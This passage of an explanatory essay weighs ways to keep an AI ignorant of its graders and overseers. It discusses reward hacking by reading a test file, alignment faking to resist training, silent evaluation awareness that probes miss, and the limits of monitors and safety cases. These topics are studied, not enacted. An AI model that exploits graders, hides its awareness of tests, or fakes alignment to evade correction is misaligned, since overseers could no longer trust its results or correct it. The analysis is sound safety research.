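Donnelly and colleagues built a model in which researchers can check for silent awareness of tests. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, but to leave evaluations and the sign out of its reasoning. The sign seemed to depend on what the model believed, since it appeared in fewer than 1% of answers when they stated in the prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation.

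They then tried to predict the sign from the preceding internal activity, using simple probes, a method that translates activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activity. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median AUC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively. On one set, all three were close to chance.

This was a single model, and its awareness depended heavily on obvious cues such as multiple-choice formats. Donnelly and colleagues consider that an easy case for the tools. The tools had also not been part of the model's training, so training had given it no incentive to evade them. A penalty based on these tools would miss much of an AI's awareness from the start and might teach it to hide the rest.

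### Making the excluded facts useless

Developers can also change the tasks, rather than the AI, so that knowing about the grader no longer raises the score. This reduces Δ itself. For example, they can grade mathematics with a sound proof checker and brackets with a load test that covers every angle.

Testing every angle may take a lot of resources, but an unpredictable test can have part of the same effect. In the earlier choice between a thin bracket and a full one, the AI gained 1.6 points by opening the test file first. Suppose the developers instead choose the test at random after the AI submits its design, with the same 40% chance of a three-angle test. The AI then has nothing to look up, so it submits the full bracket and gets 6 points, which is the best it can do.

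The model can still benefit from knowing how the developers choose between tests. If they used the three-angle test more than 60% of the time, the thin bracket would have the higher expected score. Drawing three new angles for each test would remove the advantage of a bracket built for three fixed angles. But a bracket that is weak at a tenth of all angles would still pass 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. With 30 random angles, it would pass only 4% of the time.

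Human or AI raters pose the same problem. If developers draw a different rater for each report, the AI no longer benefits from knowing one rater's tastes, but it still benefits from knowing the tastes most raters share. Christiano's suggestion of using other AI systems to make training too complex to predict would have this problem too, because AI graders can have consistent biases, such as unusual strictness about grammar.

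In a virtual world of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant proposed, there may be no human tastes to learn, but the score depends on the simulator. Developers could vary the simulator's settings from task to task, such as how finely it divides a bracket when calculating stress. A design would then have to work under all of them. The AI would still benefit from knowing about any simulator errors common to every setting.

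Unlike fines and decoys, better graders also work against bypass. If an AI has a habit of thinning brackets in directions the test ignores, the habit stops raising its score once the test covers those directions, whether or not the AI knows why. The evidence for better graders is also more direct than for most protections, since LongCat-Flash-Prover mostly stopped cheating once its developers repaired the proof checker.

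However, developers have to find the flaws first, and Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1's computer-use environments shows how common they can be. For tasks such as writing a report that a client will like, the client's tastes matter however the work is graded.

### Changing the objective

Designers could also give an AI an objective that doesn't credit certain ways of succeeding. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for "delicate state", a part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. A user's political beliefs are one example, since designers may not want a recommendation system to gain clicks by changing them.

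An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of R(a, Z(a)), where R is the reward and Z(a) is the delicate state that results from a. A path-specific agent instead maximises the expected value of R(a, Z(ā)), where ā is a default action that the designers choose. It evaluates every action as if the delicate state were the one that would result from the default.

In one illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as though the person will stay on the path, so it has no reason to push them and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

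If designers treated the reviewers as delicate state, the engineering AI would have no incentive to influence them. But it would still gain from knowing what they like, so this treatment would not make it ignorant.

Designers could instead treat the AI's own knowledge of the load test as the delicate state, with leaving the file closed as the default. They would score the AI's decision about whether to open the file using a bracket from a copy that had not read it. Opening the file would then add nothing to the score, so the AI would have no incentive to seek the excluded facts. But it would still have an incentive to use them. Like the agent that finds the path clear, it would use the three angles if it came across them by accident in a client's attachment.

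The method also relies on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that side effects alone are unlikely to harm the delicate state. In their simulation of a recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An AI's ignorance is probably unstable in this sense, because the AI keeps getting information from scores and instructions without looking for it.

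Calculating what would have happened under the default is also difficult. Experiments alone generally can't establish this beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. This may be easier for software than for people, since developers can run a second copy of the AI.

A simpler change is to reward only immediate results. Suppose opening the file takes time worth 3 points and raises the score of each bracket by 1.6. An AI that cares about its total score should open the file if it has at least two brackets to design, while one that cares only about the current bracket should not. Rewarding only immediate results removes the incentive to investigate now for the sake of later tasks, but not the incentive to take a quick look. It also doesn't prevent bypass, even though the theorem about world models doesn't apply to agents with immediate goals.

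### Keeping the facts out of the network

An AI can't use facts that it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew much less about that subject but were about as capable in others. They also substantially resisted being taught it later, over as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid a method that had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining.

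This kind of ignorance is more durable than a preference usually is, because there is nothing hidden for later training to uncover. But the 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the text in the models' original training, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not much. Competence training also keeps producing scores, which give the model new evidence about graders that document filters cannot remove.

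The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a passage in their context supplied them. An ignorance preference is supposed to prevent this. If the engineering AI were merely uninformed, it would have no reason to ignore the three angles when it came across them in an attachment.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without knowing any particular fact. Experiments by Tice and colleagues fit this. Removing most text about AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, but adding examples of good behaviour reduced them much more. Many of those examples described an AI that considered a bad action and decided against it.

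For an ignorance preference, the two methods conflict. Documents about an AI that notices a grading script and leaves it closed may teach restraint well, but the model also learns from them that grading scripts exist and might be worth opening. Designers could keep such examples vague while filtering out technical details. Tice and colleagues suggest something similar for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

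Another approach lets the network learn the facts but confines them to a part that developers can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this idea. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of a network's parameters for biology. Documents labelled as biology updated only those parameters. The researchers switched the reserved parameters off for some of the other documents, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. At the end of training, they deleted the reserved parameters by setting them to zero.

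Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to its usual level then took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 for a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method. The technique made training about 5% or 6% less efficient. The largest of these models had only 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues expect that these models, like the filtered ones, can still use facts supplied in a prompt.

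The method can still work when some labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the permanent part of the network learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, about 0.7% as many. Once the reserved part had started to specialise in Spanish, it absorbed most of what the unlabelled stories taught.

The engineering AI's developers would need this method to separate two kinds of knowledge that are much harder to tell apart than English and Spanish. The AI learns something about both metal and the load test from a high score for a thin bracket, and nobody can label which part of the resulting update belongs to which. If the network stored both kinds of knowledge together, deleting the reserved part would either leave the knowledge of the test in place or remove some of the AI's engineering skill.

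### Letting the AI guard its own preference

An AI that valued its ignorance might try to protect that preference from training. Tice and colleagues describe a related possibility called goal guarding, in which a model recognises that it is being trained and pretends to be aligned so that training won't change its preferences.

To deliberately resist the erosion of its ignorance preference, the engineering AI would have to notice that it was in training, know that opening the load-test file increased its reward, and predict how the resulting updates would change it. These are exactly the facts it is supposed to avoid, so it would lose more of its ignorance as it came to understand the threat better.

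The skill would also be dangerous, because an AI that could protect this preference from training could protect a mistaken goal from its developers' corrections in the same way. One reason to want an AI that knows little about its training is to make such resistance harder.

However, an AI can keep a preference without understanding what threatens it. Someone who never reads other people's letters can keep that habit for life without working out what might tempt them to break it. In the toy model, an AI that leaves the file closed produces no training examples showing what it would gain by opening it. Acting on the preference therefore protects it, and the AI needs only a rough idea of what to leave alone.

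How long such a habit lasts depends on how often the AI initially breaks it and how the AI is trained. With the earlier values of η = 0.1 and Δ = 0.10, an AI that initially opens the file on one task in 10,000 would take about a million updates under plain gradient ascent to open it on half of its tasks. Under the natural policy gradient, it would take about 920, provided that each update uses enough attempts to include some breaches. The AI could also still forget the habit, bypass it, or lose it through spillover from other habits, such as reading every attachment.

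People or a second AI could protect the preference from outside. Arbital considers a design in which people approve each new subject before the AI may model it, and notes how much vigilance this would take if the AI asked to model a new aspect of human behaviour every second, or 86,400 times a day. A second AI could make these decisions faster, and it could know all about the graders without passing that knowledge on. The engineering AI would then not need to know the excluded facts in order to avoid them, but the second AI would still have to detect when the engineering AI was using them.

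The table sets out what each protection would do for the engineering AI.

| Protection | Pressure removed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with decoys | Fines outweigh the reward for opening the file | Rewards the AI for recognising decoys |
| Anchoring to an earlier copy | Limits how far reward can move the preference | Holds back useful learning too |
| Teaching the preference last | No competence training follows | The AI already has the knowledge and habits |
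| Penalising internal signs | Makes detectable use of the facts costly | Detectors are unreliable, and training can favour evasion |
| Better or less predictable graders | Reduces what the facts are worth | Some tasks depend on the judge's tastes |
| Path-specific objective | No reward for seeking the facts | The AI still uses facts it comes across |
| Immediate goals | No reward for investigating for later tasks | A quick look can still pay |
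| Filtering or removable parameters | Leaves less knowledge to exploit | Scores and documents can supply the facts again |
| Deliberate self-guarding | The AI resists changes to its preference | Requires the excluded facts |
| Habit | Few breaches for training to reinforce | No defence against forgetting, spillover or bypass |

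## Is a system kept ignorant worth its cost?

A protection that works may still make an AI too weak to be worth building. The argument's fifth premise is that developers will reject any such protection, however much safer it makes the AI. Nobody has measured how an ignorance preference affects safety or usefulness, so both sides rely on informal arguments, most of them made by a few alignment researchers between 2015 and 2021. Many of those arguments are about a stricter proposal, an AI that knows little about people in general, not just about its overseers.

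### Easier oversight

In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, Scott Garrabrant gave what he had come to see as the strongest reason for avoiding human models, which he felt *Thoughts on Human Models* had left out. Garrabrant guessed that after 20 years of hard work, researchers might be able to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people to manipulate them from one that models them for a good reason. A ban on thinking about people at all would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. The broader ban would also rule out a lot of harmless thinking, which he considered acceptable if the AI could still do enough to help humanity avoid catastrophe.

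A monitor could raise an alarm at any sign that the engineering AI was reasoning about reviewers, without having to judge whether the AI was making a report clearer for them or hiding a crack from them.

Even this simpler monitor would be hard to build today. The tools Donnelly and colleagues tried did not reliably detect when a model silently recognized that it was being tested. But their model had learned from human text, and thoughts about people might be easier to detect in a system that had only worked with simulated metal.

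Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that such a system would be much easier to align. He saw only a small chance that it would be powerful enough to "save the world", but he wanted people to work on it anyway because no other plan satisfied him. Shah was only slightly more pessimistic about these claims. The two disagreed mainly about whether there was a better option. Shah was far more optimistic about supervising AI that does model people, and guessed that this was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

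Yudkowsky thinks a practical exclusion does not require an AI to know nothing about the excluded subject while predicting everything else perfectly. The engineering AI could know that it has reviewers who like short reports, as long as it did not know which cracks they overlook. An exclusion this loose would be much less of a drawback than one that covered every fact about people.

### How much a useful system must know about people

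Shah's main objection to avoiding human models is that a useful AI needs a lot of information about what people want. He measures this information in bits, each of which halves the number of behaviours the AI must choose between.

Suppose 1,024 brackets would fit a client's vague request, but the client would be happy with only one. The AI needs ten bits of information to identify it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With seven bits, the AI can narrow the choice to eight brackets, leaving a one-in-eight chance of picking the right one. Each further bit it lacks halves that chance.

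General rules, such as a preference for plans with few side effects, provide some of these bits, but Shah thinks they provide relatively few. An AI with enough bits to serve people well must already understand people well, even if nobody gave it an explicit model of them. Keeping it ignorant of people would therefore limit its performance.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. People could supply the missing information by writing a precise specification, but specifications tend to leave out something the writer cares about. A client might list the load, the weight limit and the position of every hole, and forget that a technician has to reach the bolts with a wrench. An AI that models its clients could guess that requirement. Kumar and Garrabrant see no obvious way to automate turning a vague request into a correct specification without modelling people.

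In "Thoughts on Human Models", Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant concede that some human ways of thinking may be worth copying because they work well, and that copying them could give an AI a lot of information about human preferences. Even an AI that had mastered theorem proving, or could build objects atom by atom, would not obviously lead to a good future, because somebody would still have to decide what to do with it. Garrabrant later said that the idea of avoiding human models had failed to catch on mainly because he had no answer when people asked what to do instead.

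The argument from bits is strongest against an AI that must know nothing about people, but an ignorance preference excludes only facts about overseers and training. The engineering AI can know that technicians, who are people, need room for a wrench without learning which angles the load test covers. It could have all ten bits about what its client wants without knowing anything about its grader. Designers can't separate the two when the client is also the judge, as with a written report.

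Some of what the AI gives up by not opening the test file has no value to its clients. Opening the file raises the AI's expected score only because the AI can then submit a thin bracket whenever the test will not expose the bracket's weakness. A developer who used that score to measure how much ignorance reduces the AI's usefulness would overestimate the reduction. It would be fairer to train one copy of the AI with the preference and one without, then test both copies' brackets at every angle.

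Keeping a system ignorant does cause other losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that limiting an AI's capabilities can hinder commercial objectives, because the same skill often has good and bad uses. Its example is coding, which helps both ordinary programmers and attackers. Similarly, knowing how companies test software helps the engineering AI write tests for clients, but also helps it exploit the tests that grade its own work.

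### Feedback on reasoning

Keeping an AI ignorant can also make it harder to supervise. Developers who judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results can reward it for getting the right answer in the right way, but their feedback also teaches the AI about the developers. For example, reviewers who marked the engineering AI's stress calculations line by line could stop it from assuming that loads come from only three angles, but the AI would learn which lines they read carefully.

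Garrabrant accepted this point and saw a risk either way. If developers reward only results, the AI has to discover how to reason by long trial and error, which he compared to evolution. It might end up reasoning in an alien way that nobody understands. If developers also judge the reasoning, the AI picks up information about people, and overseers lose the clear line between permitted and forbidden thoughts. He thought these dangers were too different to rank in advance and wanted researchers to study both.

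Keeping a system ignorant may mean giving up less than it seemed to in 2021. Researchers have since found that penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide its intentions, which gives developers a separate reason not to grade that text. They can still read it without giving the AI feedback to learn from, but if they keep adjusting the training until the reasoning looks good to them, they will still be selecting systems for how their reasoning looks.

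Shah also doubted the value of keeping human checks independent. If people approve of a design because it suits their preferences, the AI that produced it must have had some information about those preferences, so the check was never fully independent. He agreed that making checks less independent increases the risk, but thought this mattered far less than training the AI well.

### Whether developers would accept the loss

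Arbital describes the behaviorist genie's ignorance of minds as a very severe restriction that would rule out several obvious ways of making AI safe and of working out what people value. The entry still counts the genie among the few proposals that might make an AI safer without making it too weak to matter, because an AI that understood only materials and technology could still do very important things.

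In a comment under the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano wrote that he would find it "shocking" if people gave up so much capability for safety. He thought they would do so only if all reasonable ways of controlling AI had failed and either the world had become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over. Shah similarly thought developers could accept lower performance if there were strong global coordination, or if one of them suddenly got far ahead of the rest. Neither condition holds while several companies compete to sell the most capable model.

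Christiano also doubted that ignorance would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. Losing control at that point would suggest a deep fault in the system, which would probably cause harm in some other way too.

Garrabrant's argument about oversight partly answers this. It requires only that overseers can more easily notice bad behaviour in a system that is not supposed to think about people, not that the system behaves well until it learns about them. The underlying fault would remain, however, and would matter more as the system became more capable. Shah thought ignorance would reduce the danger from an AI only somewhat smarter than people, because it could not plan a successful betrayal without understanding them. But a vastly smarter AI with its own goals would probably want more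 resources. It would then have a reason to study the outside world, and it could learn about people very quickly.

Someone in the audience suggested that such an AI could reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant already considered that kind of reasoning dangerous, and he worried that an AI might need it to do anything very powerful.

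Christiano's objection about lost capability applies to an AI meant to be powerful in many fields. A program that predicts protein shapes would lose almost nothing by remaining ignorant of its overseers, but it is also unlikely to deceive them, so an ignorance preference would add little safety. The choice is harder for systems that are capable enough to find and exploit flaws in their graders, but whose work developers can check without relying on human taste. The engineering AI is such a system when it designs brackets, but not when it writes reports.

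### Relying on a secret

Christiano objected to making safety depend on what an AI does not know, comparing it to "security through obscurity". In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he strongly preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. The objection is weaker if ignorance is only an extra precaution, as when a bank locks its vault and also keeps the layout private.

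*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety argument of this kind. DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, relied partly on a model's lack of situational awareness. The review points out that a misaligned AI without this awareness could still do harm if its surroundings provided what it would otherwise have had to work out. Its examples include leaked credentials, accounts with special privileges and tools with overly broad access. If the engineering AI could send drawings straight to the factory, a dangerous bracket could bypass review even if the AI knew nothing about its reviewers.

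The review also questions how developers could show that a model lacks this awareness. A model with this awareness might still fail a small set of tests because they are too hard or too specific, a weakness that DeepMind had already acknowledged. Most of the tests involved the system's configuration, whereas a model might learn about its situation from a prompt. Each test also covered a single session, so it would miss knowledge that builds up over many sessions or in lasting memory. For example, an engineering AI that seemed ignorant of its reviewers on Monday might learn their habits by Friday from their comments on its drawings.

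### Where ignorance could still be useful

Narrow scientific and engineering tools are the best candidates for being kept ignorant. Shah would not put resources into research on avoiding human models, but still favours steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers could have people turn each client's request into a specification, then give the engineering AI only the specification and a simulator. The AI would get the information it needs about the client without interacting with the client or the reviewers. This would be slower than letting one system do everything, and the results would be only as good as the specifications.

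A company could have a general assistant write the specification, but *Thoughts on Human Models* describes only people, or systems that do not model people, doing this work. An assistant that knew the graders' tastes might write them into the specification. If the aim is only to keep the engineering AI ignorant of its graders, an assistant that understood clients but had no access to the graders might be good enough.

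A time limit would make ignorance easier to maintain. Developers could erase the engineering AI's memory after each project so that it could not accumulate knowledge about its reviewers, though it would also forget what it had learned about regular clients. They could also keep competence training short, since a strong preference erodes slowly at first in the toy model with plain gradient ascent. Stopping early would preserve most of the preference, but the AI would miss out on any skill it would have gained from further training.

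Garrabrant had a longer period in mind and hoped that AI without human models could do science that would later help people build safer systems, perhaps by leading to better brain-scanning technology. He did not want to rely on such AI forever, because the systems that shape the future must eventually take human values into account.

Ignorance could also serve as one safeguard among several. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 brackets have a dangerous flaw. Reviewers miss 10 of these if the AI has not tailored its designs to the reviewers, and 60 if it has. If the preference for ignorance works on only half of the brackets, reviewers would miss 35 instead of 60, which may justify a slightly heavier bracket.

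The benefit could disappear if developers trusted the preference too much. Suppose they cut back on reviews, so that reviewers missed 40 flawed brackets without tailoring and 80 with it. If the preference worked half the time, 60 would get through, as many as with full reviews and no preference.

General assistants are the least suitable systems to keep ignorant. They have learned from human text and feedback, and much of their work is about people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments, and research on whether developers can prevent it is at an early stage. An assistant also has to reason about graders when a customer asks it to write an exam or test a program. Its developers could ask it to ignore only its own graders, but it would have to recognise which graders were its own.

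Ignorance of training and oversight would be especially awkward for an assistant that works on AI safety, since the research requires knowledge of both. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. He wants the most competent people he can get, including people more competent than himself. An AI that avoided the subject of training could not do much of the work. But Shah also warns of hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, and an AI that understood its evaluators would be better able to produce such work.
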